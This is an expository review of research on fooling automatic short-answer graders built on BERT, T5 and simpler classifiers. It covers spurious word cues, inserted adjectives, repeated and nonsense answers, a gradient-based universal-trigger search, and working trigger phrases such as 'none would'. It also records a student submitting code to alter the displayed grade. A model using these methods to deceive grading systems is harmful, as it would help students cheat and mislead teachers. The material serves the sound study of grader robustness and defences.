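For "higher", again leaving out contradictory answers, n is 89 and p̂ is 75/89, or 0.84. Correct answers make up 2,008 of the remaining 4,470, so p₀ is 0.45 and z is about 7.5. If p₀ were one half, z would be 6.5.

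When researchers test thousands of words, some will reach a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a strict threshold, which is a z of about 5 for the 28,000 words in their main dataset. By this test, only three of the ten most successful adjectives have a firm link to correct answers. "Higher" passes easily, and "high" (5.4) and "complete" (5.1) just pass. "Low" (3.4), "small" (2.4) and "next" (1.5) fail, and "better" has a z of −2.1. A threshold suited to SciEntsBank would be somewhat lower, because short answers by schoolchildren presumably contain fewer different words. But the test also treats every occurrence as independent, which exaggerates z if most of a word's occurrences come from a few questions.

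Gardner and colleagues also argue, much more broadly, that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no feature alone gives any information about the label. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A competent reader would look at the context before deciding, and a dataset that tests understanding should force a model to do the same.

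People rarely produce such data. Gardner and colleagues imagine someone who picks reviews from a perfectly balanced pool but throws away a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, two thirds of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged but makes the bias easier to detect, so larger datasets have more words that fail the test.

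They then tested whether models learn these associations. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, gave each word alone to a fine-tuned model, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the label. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, the probability was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much data.

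SciEntsBank has about 5,000 training answers, making it much closer in size to RTE, so word associations may have a weak effect there too. Gardner and colleagues also acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input and may not show how a model treats that word in a sentence.

Replying to their broader claim, Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, agrees that such correlations are everywhere but denies that they are all equally bad. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both be correlated with positive restaurant reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentence positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" usually doesn't. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to "pizza", meaning that changing that word never changes the correct label, but it is not invariant to "amazing".

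He uses a small artificial grammar to show three ways in which words and labels can become correlated. First, reviewers may like pizza more than sushi. Second, positive reviews may use negation more or less often than negative ones. Third, even without bias in any ordinary sense, "delicious" will be correlated with the positive label unless negative reviews say "isn't delicious" as often as positive ones say "is delicious". In his grammar, all the correlations disappear only if exactly half of the sentences with each label use negation. Even then, adding or removing a negation would change the meaning of a sentence.

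A correlation is therefore necessary for this kind of fault but does not prove one. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can show which correlations a model should not use. In grading, "immediately" in the answer about the root is a spurious cue, like "pizza". "Higher" is also a spurious cue in a question about seeds, but in a question about pitch it is evidence, like "amazing", so a grader that learned to ignore it everywhere would fail on the questions about pitch.

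*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

Even a strong correlation may have no effect on a trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava's editing test on MNLI confirmed most of the cues they tried, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when that pairing is present. The corresponding odds ratio for "higher" and correct answers is about 6.8.

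They also tested 13 features based on sentiment words in film reviews, and by their criterion the classifier exploited none of them. This result is harder to interpret because their edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so they may often have replaced one word of praise with another. If the prediction stays the same after such a swap, that doesn't show that the classifier ignores words of praise.

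### Why training keeps such cues

Fine-tuning reduces cross-entropy loss, which for each training answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. A cue like "higher" can reduce this loss. A grader that uses only the overall rate of correct answers, 45%, has an average loss of 0.77 on the 89 occurrences of "higher" in correct and incorrect answers. If it learns to predict an 84% chance of "correct" whenever the word appears, the loss falls to 0.44.

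This doesn't explain why a model would keep the cue once it had learned to judge the content, since an adjective can add little when the content alone gives the right label a probability of 0.99. Research on simplified problems suggests that models may learn the cue anyway, because it is easier to learn than the content.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with it. For the simplest feature, one straight cut separates all positive examples from all negative ones. For a more complex feature, the two classes alternate in several bands, so the boundary needs more pieces. They trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling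 all the complex features did not change performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

The same thing happened with images that combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. In another test, the simple feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy.

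The presence of a word is a simple feature in roughly this sense, and comparing the meaning of two answers is a complex one. But Shah and colleagues trained their networks on artificial data and images, not on text, and the simple feature was available in every example. "Higher" occurs about 100 times in nearly 5,000 training answers, so a grader that relied on it alone would have no basis for grading about 98% of them. BERT had also learned a great deal about language before fine-tuning, which may make the content of the answers easier to use.

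Another explanation concerns the loss function. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear model with 300 inputs. One input always gave the right label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label in only 90% of the training examples but was ten times as large. The rest were random noise. The trained model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

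The margin is the model's score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so a large positive margin means a confident and correct prediction. Cross-entropy loss for two labels is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). This loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training continues to increase the margins even after the model classifies every training example correctly. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training is known to move it towards the solution that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest weights.

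Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on the reliable input. The model therefore relies more on the shortcut. It gets the remaining 10% of the training examples right by memorising their noise, which doesn't help with new examples. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noisy inputs to memorise. But a linear model that has to give every training example the same margin uses only the reliable input, if it has fewer inputs than examples.

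*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for a similar linear problem. Write β_s for the strength of the spurious feature, β_c for that of the reliable one, and α for the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature dominates early training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

In Puli and colleagues' example, the left side is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the right side is 1. If the formula carried over to BERT, the cue "higher", with α at 0.84, would have to be about 1.5 times as strong as the content. No one has measured those strengths for a grader.

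*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) extended the theory to a nonlinear network trained in the usual way, on small random batches of the data. In the paper's problem, the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so this part of the problem meets Gardner and colleagues' definition of a competency problem. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label most of the time.

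At the start of training, the network's responses to the cue and to the real pattern both grow exponentially, but the cue has a large head start. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently by the cue alone. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to further learning, so the network hardly learns the real pattern. After training, it follows the cue on nearly every example and is therefore wrong on nearly all those where the cue disagrees with the label.

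The proof applies only when exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more frequent exceptions, the network eventually learned the real pattern but also kept the cue, in a separate group of neurons. Grading is probably closer to these simulations, since 14 of the 89 occurrences of "higher" (16%) are in incorrect answers. A grader could then judge most answers by their content but still respond to the word when the content leaves its prediction uncertain.

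Other work from 2026 supports parts of this explanation and complicates others:

- *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports a bias towards simple features in transformers, the family of models to which BERT and T5 belong. It lists specific words and phrases among the easy features that a language model can use.
- Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a model moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when it has enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. On this view, a small dataset like SciEntsBank could leave a grader with its shortcuts.
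- *Position* (2026), an essay on how models develop during training, cites evidence that language models first learn how common single words and word pairs are. But it warns that the real bias may be towards frequent patterns, which often happen to be simple.
- *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) agrees that shortcuts have an early advantage, but finds that the random variation between small batches favours the reliable features in the long run. Training on all the data at once favours shortcuts.

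The last result could count against the explanation for BERT, which Filighera and colleagues fine-tuned in batches of 32. It doesn't necessarily contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose simulations used batches of 5,000. But the best BERT grader was trained for only three passes through the data, which may have been too few for an early advantage to disappear. Nobody has followed a short answer grader through training to see when it starts responding to particular adjectives.

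### Learned cues or doubtful answers

Filighera and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to unreliable correlations in the training data, citing research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that image classifiers use patterns that do predict the label but that people can't see. They call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

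To test this, they altered training images imperceptibly until a classifier mislabelled them, for example as a cat instead of a dog. They then relabelled each image with the wrong class the classifier had chosen and trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet when the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, on a dataset with ten classes. It still reached 43.7% when all the images of one class received the same wrong label, so that learning from their visible content would lead to wrong answers. Normal training gives 95.3%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that also helps identify real cats and dogs.

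As Ilyas and colleagues point out, this shows only that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, not that all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit only a blind spot in one set of trained weights. A comparable experiment for graders would be to label the altered answers that fooled the grader "correct", train a new grader on them and test it on ordinary answers. Filighera and colleagues did not do this, so their results could include both kinds.

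The word counts are some evidence for learned cues. The candidate words came from the Brown Corpus, not from SciEntsBank, so the search did not favour words that tend to accompany correct answers. Yet six of the ten most effective adjectives do. But Filighera and colleagues give no counts for the words that failed. Perhaps most adjectives in the training answers also tend to accompany correct answers, since adjectives in general do. A better test would compare the log-likelihood ratio of all 200 candidate words with how often each worked. If learned cues explain the effect, words with higher ratios should succeed more often, and words like "better" should mostly fail.

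Which words succeeded may also depend more on the 26 answers than on the grader. Many different words could flip the same answer, and if BERT was close to undecided, almost any change might have been enough. Researchers could test this by inserting the same words into correct answers that BERT was equally unsure about. A learned cue for "correct" should rarely make BERT reject such an answer, whereas general instability should change labels in both directions. Experiments that plant a cue in the training data can separate these explanations more cleanly, because the researchers know in advance which word the model should respond to.

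Two side effects of the insertions could also have contributed. Some of the altered answers are odd English, and it is hard to predict how a model will grade phrasing unlike anything in its training data. Every insertion also makes the answer one word longer, and correct answers in SciEntsBank tend to be longer than incorrect ones, so a grader that had learned to associate length with correctness would be slightly more likely to accept the answer whichever word the pupil added.

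## The same insertions in four languages, and the effect of answer length

*A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems* (Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues, 2024) tested the insertions in English, German, French and Spanish on a much simpler grader than BERT. The simpler grader has no pretrained word vectors, so it can't treat "entire" like "complete". It still accepted many of the altered answers, which makes answer length a more plausible cause.

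### Random words at every noun

The answers respond to three science questions (1, 2 and 10) from ASAP-SAS, a public dataset of short answers by high school students. Question 2 describes an experiment on how far different plastics stretch and asks for two ways to improve it. Human raters gave each answer 0 to 3 points, or 0 to 2 for question 10. Students wrote roughly 1,700 to 2,200 answers per question. Crowd workers answered the same questions in all four languages, adding 187 to 393 answers per question in each language. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues also used a random sample of 300 student answers per question to have a student set of similar size.

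Their grader is a support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between answers with different scores. It represents each answer as a list of numbers that describe only the answer's length and its short sequences of characters and words. The researchers trained a separate grader for each question in each set, 18 in all.

Filighera and colleagues had added one word at a time and searched through several hundred versions of each answer. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues inserted random words without searching. In answers with zero points, they added an adjective from a list of 100 common ones to every noun, before it in English and German and after it in French and Spanish. In a separate attack, they inserted random adverbs, one per sentence in English and one at the first suitable place in the other languages. By drawing different words for the same wrong answers, they made 1,000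 altered answers per question and method in each set.

Inserted adjectives can make an answer read very oddly. One English answer about the plastics gained 19 adjectives and grew from 66 words to 85, with phrases such as "both christian trials" and "one nuclear trial", but it still received at least one point.

The table gives the adversarial rejection rate, which is the share of altered answers that the grader correctly scored as zero.

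| Set of answers | Adjectives, question 1 | Adjectives, question 2 | Adjectives, question 10 | Adverbs, question 1 | Adverbs, question 2 | Adverbs, question 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, students | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| English, 300 student answers | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| English, crowd workers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
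| German | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The graders for question 1 rejected nearly everything in every language. On the other two questions, the French graders did well and the ones trained on student answers did badly, although the full student set has by far the most training data. Most of the accepted answers with adjectives received a single point, but some went from zero to full marks.

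These rates don't measure how often the inserted words caused a grader to accept a wrong answer. Filighera and colleagues attacked only answers that their graders had already rejected, but Laarmann-Quante and colleagues report no rejection rate for the unaltered answers, so their graders may have accepted some of them anyway. In French, 8 of the 1,000 answers to question 1 with an added adverb got full marks, and all 8 were versions of one person's answer with different adverbs. That answer may well have got full marks without any adverb. However, the graders had probably seen the original wrong answers in training, labelled zero, since the paper mentions no separate test set for the attack. This should have made the altered copies easier to reject.

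### Too few worthless answers to learn from

The grader trained on 300 student answers accepted every altered answer to question 10 and about 70% of those to question 2. On both questions it also gave points to random text from the Brown Corpus and to nearly all the random text in German, French and Spanish, which were not in its training data. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suggest that it had too few training answers with a score of zero. Of the 300 answers to question 10, 51 scored zero, compared with 43 for question 2 and 68 for question 1, where the grader did much better.

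This may not be the whole explanation. On question 10, the same grader rejected almost all nonsense made from pieces of real answers, so it had learned to give some answers a zero. But a grader must also score text that shares almost nothing with its training answers, and here it seems to have given such text at least one point.

The usual measure of a grader's quality did not reveal the problem. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with human scores and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

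κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij.

O_ij is the number of answers that received score i from people and j from the grader, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. Because the differences are squared, giving one point to a worthless answer counts as a small error. Suppose 51 of 300 answers deserve zero, 125 deserve one point and 124 deserve two. If a grader gives one point to all 51 worthless answers and scores the rest perfectly, it never gives a zero, but its kappa is still 1 − 51/239, or 0.79, which most researchers would call good agreement.

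The real graders show how little kappa has to do with rejecting altered answers:

| Grader | Share of zero-scored answers | Kappa on real answers | Rejection rate, adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 student answers, question 10 | 17% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| English crowd workers, question 10 | 38% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| All student answers, question 10 | 18% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| English crowd workers, question 2 | 59% | 0.15 | 1.00 |

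Across all 18 graders, the rejection rate for adjectives correlates at about 0.7 with the share of zero-scored answers, but only at about 0.1 with kappa. These figures are rough because there are so few graders and some were trained on overlapping data. The rejection rate alone is also not enough to judge a grader. The grader in the last row rejected every altered answer but barely agreed with people about real ones, and a grader that gave everyone zero would have a perfect rejection rate.

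A shortage of wrong answers can hardly explain why BERT failed on SciEntsBank, where about half of the training answers are labelled incorrect.

### Longer answers, better marks

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues point out that some of the inserted adjectives may never have occurred in the training answers. A support vector machine has no information about what such a word means and has learned no link between it and a score. Inserting the word adds a few familiar character sequences, breaks up word sequences such as "experimental design" and makes the answer longer.

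Length is the most obvious explanation, because it is one of the grader's features and wrong answers are shorter than correct ones on average in every set. It could also explain why adjectives, which add more words, fooled the graders more often than adverbs. On questions 2 and 10, adjectives fooled them more often in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the other two were ties. On question 1, adverbs were slightly more effective in three of the six sets, by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, inserting more adjectives also breaks up more word sequences and adds more new material that could affect the grade, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

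Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, tested length more directly by repeating every answer once or twice, which makes it longer without adding information. They took a RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI and fine-tuned it separately on SciEntsBank and on Beetle, a collection of answers that students gave to a tutoring system. The resulting graders labeled each answer as either correct or incorrect. In both datasets, the median correct answer is longer than the median incorrect one, at 60 versus 51 characters in SciEntsBank and 54 versus 41 in Beetle.

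The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that the grader correctly rejected.

| Test set | As written | Repeated once | Repeated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank, unseen answers | 87.6 | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen questions | 74.7 | 61.6 | 51.7 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen domains | 74.5 | 58.9 | 48.7 |
| Beetle, unseen answers | 90.5 | 73.8 | 62.4 |
| Beetle, unseen questions | 89.5 | 69.1 | 58.9 |

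A student could use repetition to fool the grader without knowing anything about it. A single repetition of the unseen SciEntsBank answers lowered RoBERTa's performance by 15 points, about as much as the best of several hundred insertions lowered T5's, although the models and labels differ. The share of correct answers that the grader accepted also rose by 2 to 16 points after two repetitions. If repetition had only made its grading more random, it should have rejected more correct answers.

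Willms and Padó then tested the grader on nonsense texts made of random words from the test answers, with 200 texts in each of three length ranges for each dataset. The grader rejected 96 to 98% of the short texts and 83 to 90% of the average-length texts, but only 33 to 43% of the long ones.

Both tests change more than length. Repeating an answer also repeats its keywords, and a longer random text is likely to contain more words that belong in a correct answer, so some of the effect could come from these words.

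The results also don't carry over easily to a single inserted word. Repeating a typical wrong SciEntsBank answer adds about 50 characters, while "higher" and a space add seven. If the effect grew in proportion to the added length, the grader would lose about 2 points from one such word, far less than the 10 to 21 points that BERT and T5 lost on SciEntsBank. In that experiment, every version was one word longer, yet most versions failed, even for the 26 unseen answers on which BERT could be fooled. Length may have helped the successful words, but it can't explain why they worked and others didn't. Length better explains Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' results, where an answer could gain 19 words at once.

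### Separating a word from its length

When Willms and Padó removed all adjectives from the correct answers, the share that the grader accepted fell by 16 to 31 points. Removing all adverbs lowered it by 1 to 22 points. Some of the shortened answers had become wrong. Without "damaged", the answer "There is a damaged bulb" no longer mentions the damage, and the program counted "not" as an adverb, so removing adverbs also removed negations. Nobody regraded the shortened answers, so it isn't known how many plainly worded answers the grader rejected unfairly.

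The shortened answers might also have failed because they were shorter. To check this, Willms and Padó replaced each deleted word with a dash or a filler such as "thing". The dashes gave almost the same results as the deletions on all but one test set, so they concluded that length had only a minor effect. They did not run a similar check for added words.

Condor and Pardos (2024), in *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that the wording of an addition matters too. They trained a program by trial and error to edit answers about the pitch of a tapped glass so that a BERT grader (kappa 0.79) would score them higher. In one experiment, the program could delete parts of the answer or add any of ten unhelpful phrases of three to five words.

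In the most successful 5% of attempts, 84% of the edits added the phrase "sound is more dense", often several times in a row. Most of the other phrases were at least as long, so length alone is unlikely to explain why the program used this one so often. The grader may have responded to "more dense", which also occurs in a correct point about water. But a program trained this way can end up repeating one phrase even if others work almost as well, and the experiment covered only one question.

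A cleaner test would insert two words of equal length, and for BERT an equal number of tokens, at the same place in the same wrong answer. One word would tend to accompany correct answers, such as "higher", and the other would have no link to any label, perhaps "yellow". If only length matters, the two words should fool the grader equally often. No study of short answer grading appears to have run this test.

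An even simpler check is possible for the support vector machine. Length is a separate feature there, so researchers could retrain the grader without it and repeat the attack. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues leave the role of length to future work, but they have published their code and all the altered answers.

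## Nonsense answers and trigger phrases that graders accept

Researchers had fooled automatic short-answer graders before anyone tried inserting single adjectives and adverbs. In 2020, one group gave graders nonsense answers, and another put fixed phrases in front of wrong answers and asked students to look for weaknesses by hand. A teacher would spot most of these answers more easily than an inserted "immediately", but they show more clearly what a grader's decision depends on.

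### Random letters and shuffled words

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, used 25 methods to generate 25,000 answers that should all score zero. The crudest methods strung together random letters or random words. Most of the others drew sequences of one to five characters or words from the Brown Corpus or from real student answers, choosing common sequences more often. Of the last three methods, one listed nouns related to the question, one shuffled the words of a correct answer, and one had GPT-2, an early text generator, continue the first few words of a student's answer. For a question about how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons, a list of nouns begins "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python".

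Ding and colleagues tested two kinds of scorer on all ten ASAP-SAS questions. One was a support vector machine much like the one in the multilingual study, and the other was a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and starts from pretrained word vectors. The network agreed more closely with human raters (a kappa of 0.77, against 0.67) but was worse at rejecting nonsense. It gave a zero to an average of 53% of the generated answers, compared with 77% for the support vector machine.

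Both scorers accepted text made from student answers more often than text made from the Brown Corpus. Ding and colleagues report that up to 60% of the shuffled answers got at least one point. This figure is presumably an average over the ten questions, because some scorers did much worse on individual questions. The support vector machine for question 2, about stretching plastics, and the neural network for question 10 each accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters.

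The string in the paper's title got full marks. Ding and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" stood out in the random strings that scored highest on question 2. "Constant" contains "ns", "investigation" contains "nv", and "kg" is a useful word by itself.

These pairs may explain the full marks but probably don't explain why nearly every random string got some credit. If each character is one of 26 letters or a space, a 300-character string has only about a one in three chance of containing "kg", and about a 70% chance of containing at least one of the three pairs. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues later found the same two questions vulnerable. Their explanation, that a scorer trained on few worthless answers tends to give a point to anything unfamiliar, may fit better.

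### What shuffling shows about word order

The shuffled answers suggest that word order adds little to the score as long as the right words are there. This is easy to understand for the support vector machine, because shuffling breaks up most of its word sequences but keeps the length, every individual word and most of the character sequences. The neural network's failures are more surprising because it had access to the full word order.

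However, the acceptance rate may exaggerate the problem. The shuffled answers came from correct ones, and an answer whose score fell from three points to one still counts as accepted. Ding and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that a human rater would give these answers zero. They say "bamboo" alone is an acceptable answer to what pandas like to eat, so it is hard to see why "bamboo Pandas eat like to" should score nothing.

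Models like BERT also tolerate shuffling in other tasks. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that three such models had labelled correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of the six two-label tasks, 75 to 90% of the labels stayed correct, compared with 50% from guessing. On RTE and MRPC, two datasets from the insertion experiment, 76% and 84% stayed correct. Swapping two nouns, which often changes the meaning, had even less effect on MRPC, where 97% of the labels stayed the same.

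The sixth task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the models correctly labelled most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical. Such models can therefore use word order, but they apparently learn to rely on it only when the training labels require it.

The effect of shuffling words on a grader depends on the questions. When Willms and Padó shuffled the words in the correct unseen answers in SciEntsBank, the share that their RoBERTa grader accepted fell only from 75.1% to 70.4%. In Beetle, it fell from 88.6% to 58.5%. Many Beetle questions ask how the parts of an electrical circuit are connected, so word order often affects the content. Willms and Padó see some advantage in a grader that tolerates bad syntax, since it may help pupils who are not native speakers.

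### Defences and their cost

Ding and colleagues tried several ways to make their scorers stricter. Giving the support vector machine information about grammar, such as which adjective describes which noun, raised its rejection rate by less than 2% on average. Removing features helped far more. Without single words and character sequences, it rejected all the nonsense answers that most of the methods produced, although it still accepted some built from word sequences. But a scorer needs character sequences to recognise "bambboo" as "bamboo", so removing them makes pupils who know the answer but can't spell it lose marks. The neural network remained vulnerable to most kinds of nonsense even without character features.

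The best compromise was to add 1,000 shuffled answers to the training data as examples of wrong answers. The support vector machine then rejected most of the nonsense, including kinds it had not been trained on, with the least damage to its scoring of real answers. Such training might still make a scorer harsher towards pupils with poor grammar. Ding and colleagues warn that defences can discriminate against some groups in this way.

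They also tested two filters that would pass suspicious answers to a teacher. One used a spell checker to count non-words. It wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the real answers, and it can't detect shuffled words because their spelling is unchanged. The other flagged every answer containing a word that never occurred in the training answers. It caught more nonsense but also flagged more than half of the real answers.

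### Searching for a universal trigger

A universal trigger is a short, fixed phrase that pushes a model towards one label. A student can add one to a normal answer and still have a chance of being right, which a student who writes nonsense gives up. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for finding such phrases.

The search looks for the phrase that gives the lowest average loss, −ln p(target label), over many different texts. Trying every phrase would take too long, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million phrases of just two tokens. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the model's gradients to narrow down the candidates:

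1. Put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. For each word of the trigger, compute the gradient g of the loss. It shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of that word's vector, e.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, with vector e′, estimate the change in loss as (e′ − e) · g, and keep the words with the lowest values.
4. Try these candidates in the trigger, measure the real loss, keep the best version and repeat with another batch.

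For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, with e = (1, 0), g = (2, −1) and e′ = (0, 1). The estimated change is (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3, so the new word looks promising. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so the fourth step checks it by running the model.

For a sentiment classifier that predates BERT, the search found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the start of positive film reviews reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, adding the word "nobody" made one model label 99.4% of the entailments as contradictions. This trigger exploits a correlation in the training data, where "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions.

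### Triggers against a BERT grader

In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (July 2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing used the method to get graders to accept wrong answers. They trained ten BERT graders on SciEntsBank, following a published recipe, and attacked the one that performed best overall. They searched for triggers using 1,227 wrong answers from Beetle, because an attacker would probably not have the grader's training data. They then tested the 20 best triggers on SciEntsBank.

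One pupil was asked how to tell which of two minerals is harder and wrote "that it stay the scratch." The grader rejected this answer but accepted it with "none exits" added to the front.

The researchers also took triggers found on this grader and tried them on another of the ten graders. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each grader accepted.

| Test set | First grader, no trigger | First grader, best trigger | Second grader, no trigger | Second grader, best trigger |
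|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | 12.4 | 21.3 ("none would") | 17.7 | 32.5 ("nowhere changes") |
| Unseen questions | 27.4 | 37.5 ("none would") | 27.2 | 50.0 ("nowhere changes") |
| Unseen domains | 22.0 | 37.1 ("none elsewhere") | 29.0 | 46.1 ("anywhere.") |

Triggers found with answers about electricity also worked on answers about biology and geography, and some fooled the second grading model more often than the first. But "None would", the most effective phrase against the first model on two test sets, made the second model accept slightly fewer wrong answers than it did without a trigger.

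The two graders also had the same architecture, training recipe and training data. Some of the triggers tried on the second grader had been found using SciEntsBank's own training answers. Filighera later wrote that only an experiment that changed both the model and the data could show whether the attack would work in practice. The table also shows the best results among the triggers tested, selected after testing, but a student would have to choose a trigger beforehand.

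Filighera and colleagues consider an exam with a pass mark of 50%. If the grader accepts 37.5% of wrong answers with a trigger, a student needs to know only 20% of the answers to pass, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50. Without a trigger, the same grader accepts 27.4% of wrong answers and the student needs to know about 31%, so the trigger lowers the requirement by about 11 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that the grader accepts every right answer, even with the trigger in front, but the researchers tested the triggers only on wrong answers. On the unseen answers, "none would" raised the number that the grader labelled correct from 31 to 53, but it also raised the number labelled contradictory from about 7 to 92. A phrase with that effect could easily lose a student marks for a right answer.

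Many of the wrong answers that passed because of a trigger showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic. Like the inserted adjectives and adverbs, triggers seem to help mainly when an answer already has some merit. Their effect was much weaker than that of "nobody" on SNLI, where that one word outweighed almost any sentence.

Longer triggers were also weaker. The grader accepted 31 unseen answers with no trigger, 42 with the best three-token trigger, and only 9 with the best four-token trigger.

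It isn't clear why "none", "nowhere" and similar words should push a grader towards "correct". The modifier search similarly found "never", "hardly", "barely" and "rarely" among its best adverbs. Simple counts don't explain the pattern, since "never" occurs in only five SciEntsBank training answers, three of them correct, and the other three adverbs are almost absent.

### What students found by hand

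In *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing describe how the 24 university students attacked the same BERT grader without automatic search. Most studied computer science, but about half had no experience with language processing. They had a week to submit answers to three SciEntsBank questions and 80 computer science questions, and could earn bonus points for their final exam by reporting what they found.

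The simplest successful strategy was to use words from the reference answer. For the question about why the root grows first, the grader accepted "plant water." and "Because Chewbacca eats plant water." It also accepted "The plant needs no water", but it rejected "Because the seed needs liquid", which is much closer to the right idea. Of the 14 students who commented on the grader, six noticed this reliance on keywords and three noticed that it often ignored negation or reversed meanings. The grader accepted 10 of the 29 answers that the students labelled contradictory.

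Four students complained that small changes to an answer could change the label. One student, who may have been among the four, got a rejected answer accepted by putting "None exists" in front of it, though Filighera suspects that the trigger study inspired this attempt. Another student submitted code meant to change the displayed result to "correct".

The most common complaint, from eight students, was that the grader rejected correct answers. It accepted only 130 of the 262 answers that the students considered correct. Some of the 262 were probably answers to the computer science questions, which were not in its training data, but the students were told to concentrate on the three questions that were. In ordinary use, the rejection of correct answers could affect more students than any form of cheating.

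### Compared with single adjectives and adverbs

Random text takes no knowledge to produce, but a teacher would easily recognise it. Shuffling the words of a correct answer is useful for testing a grader but impractical for cheating, since a student who has all the right words could write the answer. A list of keywords is more practical because the student only has to guess which words the reference answer contains, and can work them into a sentence that looks like an honest mistake.

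Finding a trigger phrase takes much more skill than finding adjectives and adverbs that fool the grader, which requires only the grader's outputs. To find a trigger, the attacker needs the grader's gradients, or has to train a similar model and hope that the trigger also works on the grader. But once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it.

A trigger also doesn't need to be tested on each answer. The table shows how many extra wrong SciEntsBank answers two separately trained BERT graders accepted with each method.

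| Test set | Wrong answers | Best of several hundred one-word insertions | One fixed two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | 249 | 26 | 22 |
| Unseen questions | 368 | 61 | 37 |
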